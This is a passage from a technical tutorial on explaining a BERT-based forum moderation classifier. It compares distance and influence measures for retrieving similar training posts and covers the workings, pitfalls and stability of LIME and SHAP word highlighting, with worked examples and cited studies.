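The dot product equals the cosine similarity multiplied by both lengths. The new post's length is the same in every comparison, so training post j is certain to beat training post i if

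‖tᵢ‖ < ‖tⱼ‖ cos(h, tⱼ)

In the four-post example, A has a length of 4.47 and a cosine similarity of 1, which multiply to 4.47. C has a length of 9.06 and a cosine similarity of 0.84, which multiply to 7.60. C therefore ranks above A even though A's direction is a perfect match. In this way, a few very long vectors can rank first for many different inputs.

The same problem affects the gradient dot product and influence functions, because some gradients are far larger than others. A post that the classifier gets wrong, or is unsure about, has a large gradient, since training on it would change the weights a lot. Suppose the moderators had labelled all four posts "abusive". If we used only the gradients of the head's weights, C would have the highest dot product, about six times that of B, the second highest. A would come last, because the classifier is already almost certain about it.

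This explains why influence functions did so poorly in the table. On small colour photographs, Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions and the gradient dot product selected the same few training images with large gradients, whatever the class of the test image. Dividing by the length of each Hessian-adjusted gradient, which Barshan and colleagues had proposed as relative influence, raised the average score on the identical class test from 0.372 to 0.779.

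However, an influence function can score low on these tests and still measure influence correctly. A mislabelled or unusual post may have changed the weights more than a typical one and affected many predictions, even though it is of little use to a reviewer who wants to see similar posts.

### Why gradient cosine favours the same label

For a linear head, the gradient has a simple form. Let r be the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, where the correct answer is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The gradient for the head's weights is every product of a number in r with a number in the embedding. Hanawa and colleagues show that this gives

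gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(h, t)

where r belongs to the new post and r′ to the training post.

With two classes, the first factor, cos(r, r′), can only be 1 or −1. The classifier labels the new post "abusive" with a probability of 0.92, so its r is 0.08 for "acceptable" and −0.08 for "abusive". For any training post labeled "abusive", r′ has the same signs, so the cosine is exactly 1. For a training post labeled "acceptable", the signs are reversed and the cosine is −1.

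On the head of a two-class classifier, gradient cosine is therefore the ordinary cosine similarity, with a minus sign for posts that have the other label. Embeddings from the same transformer often all have positive cosine similarities with one another. When they do, every post with the predicted label ranks above every post with the other label, so gradient cosine passes the identical class test by construction. If a moderator had mislabelled A as "acceptable", its gradient cosine would be −1 and A would fall from first place to last, although the classifier would process it exactly as before.

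With more than two classes, the effect is weaker but in the same direction. The first factor can be negative only when the two examples have different labels.

This does not fully explain gradient cosine's success. On the subclass test, it scored 0.753, compared with 0.636 for cosine similarity in the last layer. Excluding examples with the wrong label probably helped, but Hanawa and colleagues found that cos(r, r′) alone did no better than chance at finding the right subclass. They used the gradients of the whole network, which also reflect how the earlier layers process a text.

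For a transformer with 110 million weights, the whole-network gradient for one post takes up about 440 megabytes, so 100,000 posts would need 44 terabytes. Developers can compress the gradients or use only the head's gradients, which need little storage but lose the information from earlier layers.

The software company Seldon demonstrates an approach that needs less computation in the documentation for Alibi, its explanation library. The example classifier sorts messages into 20 newsgroups. A pretrained transformer turns each message into an embedding, and Seldon trains only a small network on top of it, so each gradient has relatively few components. To save time, the search also covers only 1,000 of the 14,604 training messages. For an advert offering a pair of items in an oak finish with black grilles, apparently loudspeakers, the three most similar messages were an advert for window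 shades, a request to buy old toys and a list of used computer parts. All three have the right label, "misc.forsale", but little else in common with the advert. A search through the full training set might have found something closer.

### When a few dimensions dominate

A few of the 768 numbers in a transformer embedding can determine most of the distance between two embeddings. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call these rogue dimensions. They used four pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, to embed individual tokens in Wikipedia articles, and computed the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could measure each dimension's contribution, remove the largest contributors and recompute the similarities.

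With one dimension removed from BERT's last layer, similarities based on the other 767 explained only 21% of the variation in the original similarities. For RoBERTa, the figure was 57% with one dimension removed and 30% with three removed. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

The influence of these dimensions on cosine similarity would be less of a problem if the model also relied on them heavily. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one dimension at a time to zero and measuring how much the model's word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, a mismatch that was extreme in GPT-2 and XLNet and milder in BERT's last layer. The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

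In BERT, the CLS token always comes first. A dimension that marks this position would have nearly the same value in every CLS vector, which would raise all cosine similarities without changing Euclidean distances. A similarity of 0.98 would then be weak evidence that two posts are alike, so the display should compare it with the similarity of random pairs of posts.

Standardising the embeddings removes both problems. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought cosine similarity closer to people's judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer of all four models. This is good evidence that the rogue dimensions had been obscuring information about meaning. It does not show that standardised distances reflect what a classifier uses, because the models had no classification heads and people's judgements of word similarity may have little to do with a classifier's task.

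*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 measures on 19 models with up to 7 billion parameters, scoring each measure by its rank correlation with human labels for pairs of sentences. On the ten models whose variance was spread over many dimensions, the best alternative beat cosine similarity by only 0.001 on average. On the nine models where a few dimensions held much of the variance, the best alternative beat it by 0.055. The measures that did best on these nine models limit the effect of one huge coordinate, for example by comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine similarity in both groups, and the raw dot product was the worst measure overall.

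Parupudi also suggests a simple check of how much of the total variance comes from the single most variable dimension. If all 768 dimensions varied equally, each would account for 0.13%. Parupudi counts a model as dominated when the share is above 1%, and in GPT-2 it was 41%. How a model was trained does not reliably predict the result. One model trained specifically for cosine similarity failed the check, while multilingual BERT, which had no such training, passed.

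The forum's developers can run this check on their own CLS vectors in a few seconds. They should run it after fine-tuning, since none of Parupudi's models was a fine-tuned classifier. The check is especially useful for a classifier built from a large language model, because the plain language models in the study, which included two with 7 billion parameters, were mostly in the dominated group.

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosine similarity between BERT embeddings also understates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements. It is unclear whether this bias carries over to vectors for whole posts.

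### Same scores, different neighbours

Even without rogue dimensions, the scale of each coordinate is partly arbitrary. Suppose the developers multiply the second coordinate of every embedding in the four-post example by 10 and divide its weight in the head by 10. The classifier still gives every post the same scores. But the new post is now at (2, 10), and its Euclidean distance to B grows from 1 to 10 while its distance to D is still 3, so D becomes the nearest neighbour. B's cosine similarity to the new post falls from 0.89 to 0.20.

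*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves a result of this kind for linear models that recommend products. These models learn one embedding per user and one per item, and predict a user's interest from the dot product of the two. Under one common training objective, rescaling the dimensions of the user embeddings and reversing the change in the item embeddings alters the cosine similarities between items, but not the predictions or the training loss. In one extreme case, every item has a similarity of zero with every other item. A second objective, which penalises large values in the two sets of embeddings separately, gives unique similarities, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best ones.

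They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but their proof covers only linear models. A BERT classifier whose head takes the CLS vector directly does have this freedom in its last step, because the final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds another, and the head could compensate for any change of scale. In practice, the pretrained weights and the details of fine-tuning determine each coordinate's scale, but nothing in training makes that scale reflect how much the coordinate matters for the decision.

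Standardised distance and head-weighted distance both avoid this problem. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 also multiplies its standard deviation by 10, so standardised distance stays the same. Head-weighted distance also stays the same, because the coordinate's weight is divided by 10 to keep its contribution to the score unchanged. However, both distances would change if the developers rotated the whole space and adjusted the head to match, while Euclidean distance and cosine similarity would not. Every measure in the first table therefore depends on at least one arbitrary choice.

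### Hubs

Some training posts, known as hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many other posts. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same example will reasonably wonder how it is relevant to the post under review.

The long vectors that dominate the dot product are one kind of hub. Euclidean distance has another kind, because posts near the centre of the training set are closer to everything. After standardising, the average squared distance from the training posts to a given post t is

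768 + ‖t‖²

so a post with a smaller ‖t‖ starts with an advantage over all the others. In two dimensions this hardly matters, because a new post usually has neighbours that are much closer than the centre. With hundreds of dimensions, most distances are nearly equal, and a small advantage can decide the ranking. If the 768 numbers were independent and followed a normal distribution, the squared distances from random posts to a typical t would have a standard deviation of about 68. A post with a ‖t‖² of 690 instead of the usual 768 would be 78 closer on average, which is more than one standard deviation. The numbers in a real embedding are correlated, so the effect is probably smaller, but it's worth measuring.

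To find hubs, the developers can retrieve neighbours for a large set of held-out posts and count how often each training post appears. Retrieving three neighbours for each of 10,000 held-out posts gives 30,000 neighbours, so the forum's 100,000 training posts appear 0.3 times each on average. A post that appears 300 times is in 3% of explanations and is worth inspecting. Using cosine similarity on centred embeddings should reduce both kinds of hub, since centring removes any shared direction and dividing by length removes the advantage of long vectors.

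### Weighting by the head

Rogue dimensions and arbitrary scales cause problems for Euclidean distance and cosine similarity because neither measure uses the head's weights. In the four-post example, the first coordinate has 84% of the variance among the training posts. Head-weighted distance multiplies each coordinate by its weight, which reduces the first coordinate's share to 5%.

Kenny and Keane (2019) developed this approach in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. A twin system pairs a neural network with a nearest-neighbour search over the same training data to explain the network's predictions. Kenny and Keane compare examples by each feature's contribution, which is the feature's value multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. If several layers separate the features from the class scores, a feature has no single weight for a class,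 so they estimate the contributions with an existing method such as DeepLIFT, which traces a class score back through the network.

They measured agreement, the share of test cases for which the nearest neighbours' vote gave the same label as the network. On seven tabular datasets, agreement averaged 0.911 with unweighted features, 0.933 with weights from LIME and 0.990 with contributions from DeepLIFT. In five tests with images, contributions raised average agreement from 0.849 to 0.996. The lowest unweighted score, 0.705, came from a large pretrained image network that they had not fine-tuned for the task, and contributions raised it to 0.984. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) used ordinary cosine similarity in the last layer of another image network. On the same set of photographs, the single nearest neighbour agreed with that network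 88% of the time.

These figures probably overstate the benefit for the forum, because Kenny and Keane removed the training cases that the network misclassified. They report that agreement was lower with those cases left in, although the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

A second reason is that, with more than two classes, the method weights each case by the weights of the class that the network predicts for it. The network's prediction therefore helps determine the coordinates that the search uses to predict it. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an advantage, since the search finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class for similar reasons. But it also partly builds in high agreement, much as gradient cosine does. On the three tables with more than two classes, average agreement rose from 0.863 to 1.000. On the four with two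 classes, where every case gets the same treatment, it rose from 0.947 to 0.983. The forum has two classes, so the smaller gain is more relevant.

None of these networks was a transformer or used text, but the calculation is the same for any linear head. It also takes almost no compute, because the developers only have to multiply each stored embedding by w before building the index.

### Matching the distance to the purpose

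Standardised Euclidean distance is a sensible default for the reviewer's table of similar posts. It handles rogue dimensions and does not depend on the scale of the coordinates. It also uses no labels, so the table can still reveal disagreement. Cosine similarity on standardised embeddings is a reasonable alternative, particularly if the developers find many hubs.

If the reviewer wants to see posts that got a similar score for similar reasons, head-weighted distance is the better choice. It tends to ignore resemblances that don't affect the score, such as a shared topic, so some of its examples may look less like the new post. If the standardised list is mostly posts about referees and the head-weighted list is mostly insults aimed at many kinds of people, the topic probably had little effect on the decision.

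Developers looking for training posts that shaped the decision, for instance to find labelling errors, need influence functions or another gradient-based measure. They should expect unusual and mislabelled posts to rank near the top. Gradient cosine gives more typical examples, but anyone who shows them to a reviewer should explain that it favours posts with the predicted label. The raw dot product has no clear use in this setting.

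Before choosing a measure, the developers could retrieve the three nearest training posts for each of a few hundred held-out posts, using both standardised and head-weighted distance, and count how many posts the two lists share. If the overlap is high, the choice hardly matters. Otherwise, the reviewer's display should show which measure produced each list, because "similar" means something different under each.

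## Highlighting words with LIME

A list of neighbours doesn't show the reviewer which words in a post raised or lowered its score. LIME estimates this by deleting words. Ribeiro's open-source LIME library differs from the original paper by Ribeiro and colleagues in details that can affect the highlight colours. The steps below follow the library, based on its official documentation and the copy of its source code at uithub.

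### From a post to coloured words

For example, the library splits the post "The ref was a clown again tonight" into seven distinct words and makes 4,999 altered copies of it. For each copy, it picks a number from 1 to 7, all equally likely, and deletes that many words at random. It sends the copies and the original to the classifier, which returns a probability of "abusive" for each.

Copies that keep most of the post count for more. If a copy has lost a fraction t of the words, its weight is

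π = exp(−D² / 2σ²), with D = 100 × (1 − √(1 − t))

D is 100 times the cosine distance between the copy and the original, with each text represented as a row of ones and zeros recording which words are present. The kernel width σ controls how fast the weight falls as D grows, and the library sets it to 25. The paper's formula doesn't have the factor of 2.

Here are the original and four possible copies, with invented probabilities:

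| Text | Words deleted | Weight | Probability of "abusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ref was a clown again tonight. | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| The ref was a again tonight. | 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| The was a clown again tonight. | 1 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| ref clown tonight. | 4 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| was a. | 5 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The library now fits a surrogate model, which adds a constant and one weight for each word that is present:

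g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + w₇z₇

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is in the copy and 0 if it isn't. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the surrogate that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy, so the sum is the surrogate's squared error, weighted toward the closest copies. The term Ω(g) keeps the explanation short. For text, it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite otherwise.

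Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so the paper picks them with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets many weights to zero. By default, the library shows up to 10 words, which it chooses by fitting all the words once and keeping those with the largest weights. If the user asks for six or fewer, it instead adds one word at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. In both cases, it then refits the surrogate on the chosen words using ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights.

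Finally, the library colours the chosen words according to the sign and size of their weights, which are in units of probability. In an example that comes with the library, a classifier gives a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12 towards that class. Deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the classifier's new output is close to that.

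### Two words that don't add up

This arithmetic works only when the effects of words add up. Suppose a classifier of film reviews gives these probabilities of "positive":

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not good | 0.1 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.3 |
| (empty) | 0.5 |

If all four texts count equally and there is no ridge penalty, a word's weight is the average probability with the word minus the average without it. For "not" this is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 − (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = −0.5. For "good" it is (0.1 + 0.9)/2 − (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = +0.1.

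The display would therefore colour "good" as a word that makes "not good" more positive, even though adding "good" after "not" lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1. The weight of +0.1 is the average of this 0.2 drop and the 0.4 rise from adding "good" to an empty text.

The classifier's four outputs fit this formula exactly:

f = 0.5 − 0.2 × not + 0.4 × good − 0.6 × (not × good)

The last term, −0.6, counts only when both "not" and "good" are present. A linear surrogate has no such term, so the fit splits the −0.6 equally between the two words. "Not" gets −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, and "good" gets 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

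Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the user the result. The library reports R², the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate reproduces. With equal weights, R² here is 0.74, which is some sign of a problem.

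With the library's default settings, that hint disappears. The library deletes at least one word from every copy, so "not good" appears only once among the 5,000 texts, and the kernel gives the empty text almost no weight. Nearly all the weight falls on "good" alone and "not" alone, and a linear model can fit two points almost perfectly. The calculated weights are about −0.41 for "not" and +0.19 for "good", with an R² of 0.998. Yet the surrogate predicts 0.49 for "not good", while the classifier gives 0.1.

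Longer texts should rarely be this bad, because many of their copies lose only a word or two. Still, developers should compare the classifier's probability for the original text with the surrogate's prediction, which the library also returns. They can also delete the highlighted words one at a time, which takes one query per word. Deleting "good" from "not good" would show that the word lowers the score.

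### What theory guarantees

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, studied whether LIME gives sensible weights for models simple enough that we already know the right answer. They analysed the library's default version without the step that selects a few words.

They first proved that, as the number of copies grows, the weights approach fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and the settings. But the proof requires a number of copies that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e^(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width divided by 100. At the default width, the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that 5,000 copies are enough, although the weights from 5,000 copies matched the theory well in their experiments.

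They also proved that the limiting weights are additive. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its LIME weights are the sums of theirs. So if an ensemble averages two classifiers' probabilities, its explanation is the average of their explanations, apart from sampling noise.

When the kernel is very wide, a word's weight depends roughly on how the model's average output over copies containing that word compares with the typical average for copies containing other words. For the forum, "ref" would get a high weight if copies containing it scored higher on average than copies containing "again" or "tonight".

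If a model outputs 1 whenever a particular word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0. For a linear model based on TF-IDF, a word count that gives rare words more importance, a word's LIME weight is about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient for that word and the word's TF-IDF value.

Mardaoui and Garreau also tested LIME on a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything". On a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave these three words high weights and the others weights near zero. LIME found the right words, but highlighting them doesn't show a reader that "food" is enough on its own, while "about" and "everything" work only as a pair.

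Unlike transformers, these simple models ignore word order. Convergence and additivity probably hold for transformers too, because they follow from the way LIME samples and fits. But the results about specific models don't cover how LIME treats phrases like "not good" in a BERT classifier.

### Choosing the settings

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose LIME's kernel width, and they find the default unsatisfactory. In one text, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 10 and a positive one at widths above 20, so its highlight colour depended on the width.

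The default width also makes LIME less local than its name suggests. A copy missing half its words still has a weight of 0.50. On a long text, copies missing more than a tenth of the words have about four fifths of the total weight, so the colours largely reflect how the classifier treats fragments. At a width of 10, a copy missing half its words has a weight of only about 0.01. The surrogate then describes the classifier's behaviour near the original text more closely, but fewer copies contribute much to the fit, so the developers need to generate more.

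At the speeds Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured on patents, classifying 5,000 copies would take a little over two minutes with BERT and about 42 minutes with Llama. Forum posts should take less time because they are shorter. A post of seven distinct words has only 128 possible versions, counting the original and the empty one, so the developers could classify each version once and reuse the results. Each extra distinct word doubles the number of versions, which exceeds 5,000 at 13 words.

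Another choice is whether to delete missing words or replace them. By default, the library deletes every occurrence of a word together, so "ref" gets one weight even if it appears three times. In the other mode, each position gets its own weight and the library replaces missing words with the string "UNKWORDZ". The documentation recommends this mode only for classifiers that use word order. Transformers do, so their developers should consider switching to it. The explanation library DIANNA already treats positions separately by default, according to its *Source code for lime_text*.

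BERT would break "UNKWORDZ" into meaningless fragments, and these could affect the score. BERT's mask token is probably a better replacement, because BERT was originally trained to fill in masked words. ferret, a library for explaining transformers, uses masking by default, while ELI5, another explanation library, deletes words. Masking preserves the length of the post and the position of each remaining word. But fine-tuning on labelled posts usually involves no masks, so a post full of them may be as unlike the fine-tuning data as one with missing words. If a word's colour changes when the developers switch between masking and deletion, they should not rely on it.

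Developers can highlight subword tokens instead of words, as ferret does. This follows the transformer's input more closely, but a reviewer may not understand a coloured fragment. Whole words are easier to read, provided the library splits the text sensibly. By default, LIME splits at every character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t", and "cl*wn" becomes "cl" and "wn".

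LIME treats emoji as separators by default, so it never deletes or colours them. If a clown emoji makes a post abusive, it remains in every copy, so its effect becomes part of the surrogate's constant. The forum's developers can fix this by supplying their own splitting function.

Finally, LIME explains one class at a time. By default, the library explains the second class in the list, whatever the classifier predicted. This affects only the signs of the weights when there are two classes. But if there are a dozen kinds of patent, the default could explain a class the classifier did not predict, so developers should specify the predicted class.

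### How stable the colours are

Because LIME deletes words at random from copies of the text, two runs can highlight different words. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this variation on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They ran LIME on each text with between 1,000 and 7,000 copies and compared the resulting explanations with one from the default 5,000.

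| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled for gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The explanations changed less as the number of copies grew. For film reviews, small changes in that number made a large difference when it was below about 4,000. Burger and colleagues argue that earlier research, which used only 500 copies, overestimated LIME's instability.

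The program XAIFooler tests whether small edits to a text can change its explanation without changing its meaning or predicted label. It leaves the top-ranked words and common function words alone, replaces other words with near-synonyms of the same part of speech, and keeps the replacements that change the ranking most. In a description of symptoms, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The classifier still predicted peptic ulcers, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh.

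For BERT, the next table gives the share of LIME's original top words that stayed at the top after a rerun on the same text and after the edits.

| Texts | Top words compared | Same text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled for gender bias | 2 | 87% | 71% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 3 | 85% | 74% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 72% |

About half of the change seen after editing therefore occurred even without edits. The edits also made the texts less natural. A language model's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, about doubled for the film reviews and rose fourfold for the symptom texts.

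An explanation that changes after an edit may still be correct, because the classifier may have relied on different words in the edited text. Burger and colleagues leave open how much of the instability comes from the classifier. They also used ELI5's version of LIME, which applies no distance kernel unless the user sets one, so their exact figures may not hold for the original library.

In one hate-speech detection example, XAIFooler replaced "think" with "thinking", a word that was already in the post, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first in LIME's ranking. This is probably partly because LIME treats repeated words as one. After the edit, deleting "thinking" removed two words instead of one. Giving each position its own weight would avoid this.

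For short posts, the forum can eliminate random variation by querying every version. For longer posts, the developers could run LIME five times with different random seeds and colour only the words that appear in all five explanations. This would remove highlights that depend on chance, but not errors that every run shares, such as the positive weight on "good" in "not good".

### Realistic copies and faster scores

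Random deletion also produces texts that nobody would write. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* that the classifier may behave differently on such texts than on real ones. They add that a very short text yields too few distinct copies to fit a good surrogate.

The first method, XPROA, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that converts texts to vectors and back. XPROA starts with real texts that resemble the original but get the opposite label. It generates new texts from points between pairs of their vectors, and then from points between the vectors of the resulting opposite-label texts and the vector of the original. It repeats this to find opposite-label texts closer to the original, then fits a surrogate to equal numbers of nearby texts with each label.

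The copies are more fluent, but they depend on a second neural network that is itself hard to explain. Cai and colleagues found that XPROA relied heavily on this network, so they developed XPROB, which edits real texts without a neural generator, using the short word sequences around each word. Realistic copies also make it harder to isolate the effect of a single word. If a fluent rewrite changes four words at once, the surrogate can separate their effects only by using other copies.

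Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, try to avoid the thousands of queries. They run LIME or SHAP, another word-scoring method, on about 400 sentences per class, then train a small network to predict each word's score from its embedding and the CLS vector. The trained network can score a new sentence without altered copies.

In tests on BERT classifiers for sentiment, two kinds of fake news and depression, PLEX's scores agreed with those of LIME and SHAP about 92% of the time. PLEX cut explanation time by two orders of magnitude and computation by four. Preparing its training data still takes a lot of computation, since running LIME with its defaults on 400 sentences requires two million queries. PLEX also learns to imitate LIME's scores, including the misleading ones, so high agreement with LIME is not evidence that PLEX is faithful to the classifier. PLEX best suits a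 forum that must explain a classifier's decisions on many thousands of posts and rarely changes the classifier, because a newly trained classifier would need a new PLEX network.

### SHAP and gradients

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, scores words using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For a text with n distinct words, the value of word i is

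φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum covers every subset S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are present. The result is the average effect of adding word i, over every order of adding the words to an empty text.

For "not good", the Shapley values are −0.5 and +0.1, the same as LIME's weights when all four texts count equally, so SHAP also colours "good" misleadingly. SHAP's advantage over LIME is that its values are guaranteed to add up to the difference between the text's score and the score of the empty text, here 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

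Zia and Malik (2026) explain in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* that exact Shapley values quickly become impractical as texts get longer. The seven-word post needs only 128 queries, but a text with 30 distinct words needs more than a billion. A common approximation, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted regression to a sample of the subsets, much as LIME does but with different weights.

Unlike LIME, gradient methods don't need altered copies of the text. The simplest one measures how quickly the class score would change if each number in a word's input vector changed slightly. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, but requires access to the network's internals. The effect of a tiny change to a word's vector can also differ greatly from the effect of removing the word. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, which takes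 more passes.

Published comparisons don't settle which method is best. Rahulamathavan and colleagues cite one on BERT in which gradient methods gave consistent results, and another on detecting misogyny in which SHAP and a related deletion method were more faithful. For short forum posts, exact Shapley values are practical to compute and involve no random sampling, so they are probably a better default than LIME. Gradients make more sense for long texts or many posts, if deletion tests on the forum's own classifier support them.

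### Right-to-left scripts

Zia and Malik studied the bar charts that LIME and SHAP produce for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu. The labels often ran in the wrong direction, and in the languages that use Arabic script the letters failed to join. The scores were unaffected, but they are of little use to a reviewer who cannot read the words.

To measure the damage, they drew 200 words per language as chart labels, read them back with text-recognition software, and calculated the character error rate, which is roughly the share of characters that came back wrong. Matplotlib is the library that draws the charts, and the "usual fix" rearranges the letters before plotting.

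| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8 | With the usual fix | Matplotlib 3.11.0 | With the usual fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, solves most of the problem. But it also rearranges text that the workaround has already rearranged, so charts become unreadable after an upgrade, without any error message. The remaining errors in Hebrew and Urdu come mainly from the recognition software, which has trouble with those scripts even when the labels are correct. Zia and Malik's own package, SHAP-RTL, draws readable labels with both versions.

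These tests covered chart labels, not the coloured text that LIME shows in a web page. Browsers support right-to-left writing, so that text should be less prone to these errors. A forum with Arabic or Urdu posts should still have someone who reads the language check the display, especially when a post mixes scripts.

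## Putting examples and highlighted words together

For "The ref was a clown again tonight", the list of neighbours shows that the classifier places the post near "What a clown of a ref", but not whether "clown", "ref" or something else is the reason. The coloured words show that "ref" raised the probability of "abusive", but they don't identify which training posts the classifier learned this from.

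*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a list of whole training examples leaves readers to work out what made each one relevant, which can be hard. Wallace and colleagues found that none of the neighbours they retrieved for film-review sentences and sentence pairs made sense to a person.

Word highlighting has a different gap, because it can only colour words that are in the text. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) show this with pictures. They put a red square on training pictures of sheep but not on those of cows, and the classifier then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. A standard highlighting method coloured the sheep, since there was no square to colour. The cause became visible only when they highlighted parts of the most influential training pictures.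 The forum would have the same problem if most of its acceptable training posts ended with "Sent from my phone". The classifier might then label a harmless post without that line "abusive", and colouring the post's words would not reveal why.

### Three things a coloured word can mean

One remedy is to colour the words of the retrieved examples too, but dark shading on "clown" in "What a clown of a ref" could then mean three different things.

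| Kind of highlighting | Effect of a dark word | What to measure as words change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | It raises the training post's own probability of "abusive" | The training post's class probability |
| Similarity | It brings the training post's embedding closer to the new post's | The distance between the two embeddings |
| Influence | It increases the training post's effect on the new post's prediction | The influence score |

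A small example shows how far these can diverge. As before, the new post is at (2, 1) and the head's weights are (0.2, 2). Suppose "ref" adds (3, 0) to the embedding of the training post, "clown" adds (0, 1) and the other words add nothing, so the training post is at (3, 1). Its label is "abusive". For influence, take the gradient dot product over the head's weights, which here equals

2 (1 − p) (1 − p′) (h·t)

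where p and p′ are the probabilities of "abusive" for the new post and the training post.

| Training post | Probability of "abusive" | Distance to new post | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.081 |
| Without "clown" | 0.65 | 1.41 | 0.354 |
| Without "ref" | 0.88 | 2.00 | 0.020 |

Decision highlighting would make "clown" the darkest word, while similarity highlighting would make "ref" the darkest. Influence highlighting would give "clown" the opposite colour, because removing it makes the influence more than four times as large. The classifier's prediction is less confident for the shortened post, so that post has a larger gradient.

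Influence highlighting and similarity highlighting match when there are two classes and the developers use only the head's gradients, except that the sign is reversed if the training post has the other label. They match because gradient cosine reduces to cosine similarity in this case. They can differ if the developers use gradients from the whole network.

Decision highlighting is the easiest kind to produce, because the developers can run LIME on the training post as if it were new. It is also the most likely to mislead, because it ignores the new post. "What a clown of a ref" would have the same colours in every list of examples, but readers would probably assume that the colours explain why it was included. The other two kinds depend on both the training post and the new one. Bacha and George used one training picture of a person and a dog to explain two predictions. They highlighted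 the person for a test picture labelled "person" and the dog for one labelled "dog".

Pezeshkpour and colleagues call their version training-feature attribution. The term fits both similarity and influence highlighting, which show what made a retrieved example relevant.

### Running LIME on the similarity score

To explain why a neighbour is close, the developers keep the new post's embedding fixed and delete words from the training post. They embed each altered copy, standardise the embedding as usual and compute its distance to the new post's. LIME then fits its surrogate to the negatives of these distances instead of to class probabilities, so a positive weight means that the word brings the posts closer. "What a clown of a ref" has five distinct words, so the developers can try all 32 versions. To colour the new post's words, they can keep the training post fixed and delete words from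 the new post instead.

Treating the two posts as one long text and deleting words from both at once works poorly, because a linear surrogate cannot represent an interaction between a word in one post and a word in the other (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022, *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*). Suppose the similarity is 1 if both posts contain "clown" and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations count equally, LIME gives each "clown" a weight of 0.5 and predicts a similarity of 0.25 instead of 0 when only one post contains the word. With one post held fixed, the interaction disappears and the surrogate fits exactly.

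Ramamurthy and colleagues instead approximate the distance with

(x − y)ᵀ A (x − y)

where x and y are rows of ones and zeros recording which words each text contains, and A has an entry for every pair of words. For "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard", both "harp" and "keyboard" add to the distance, but their shared entry takes some of it back, presumably because both are instruments. Any word in both texts has x − y = 0 and so contributes nothing. This method is therefore better at showing what keeps two posts apart than why they are neighbours. It would leave both "clown" and "ref" blank.

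### Matching pairs of words

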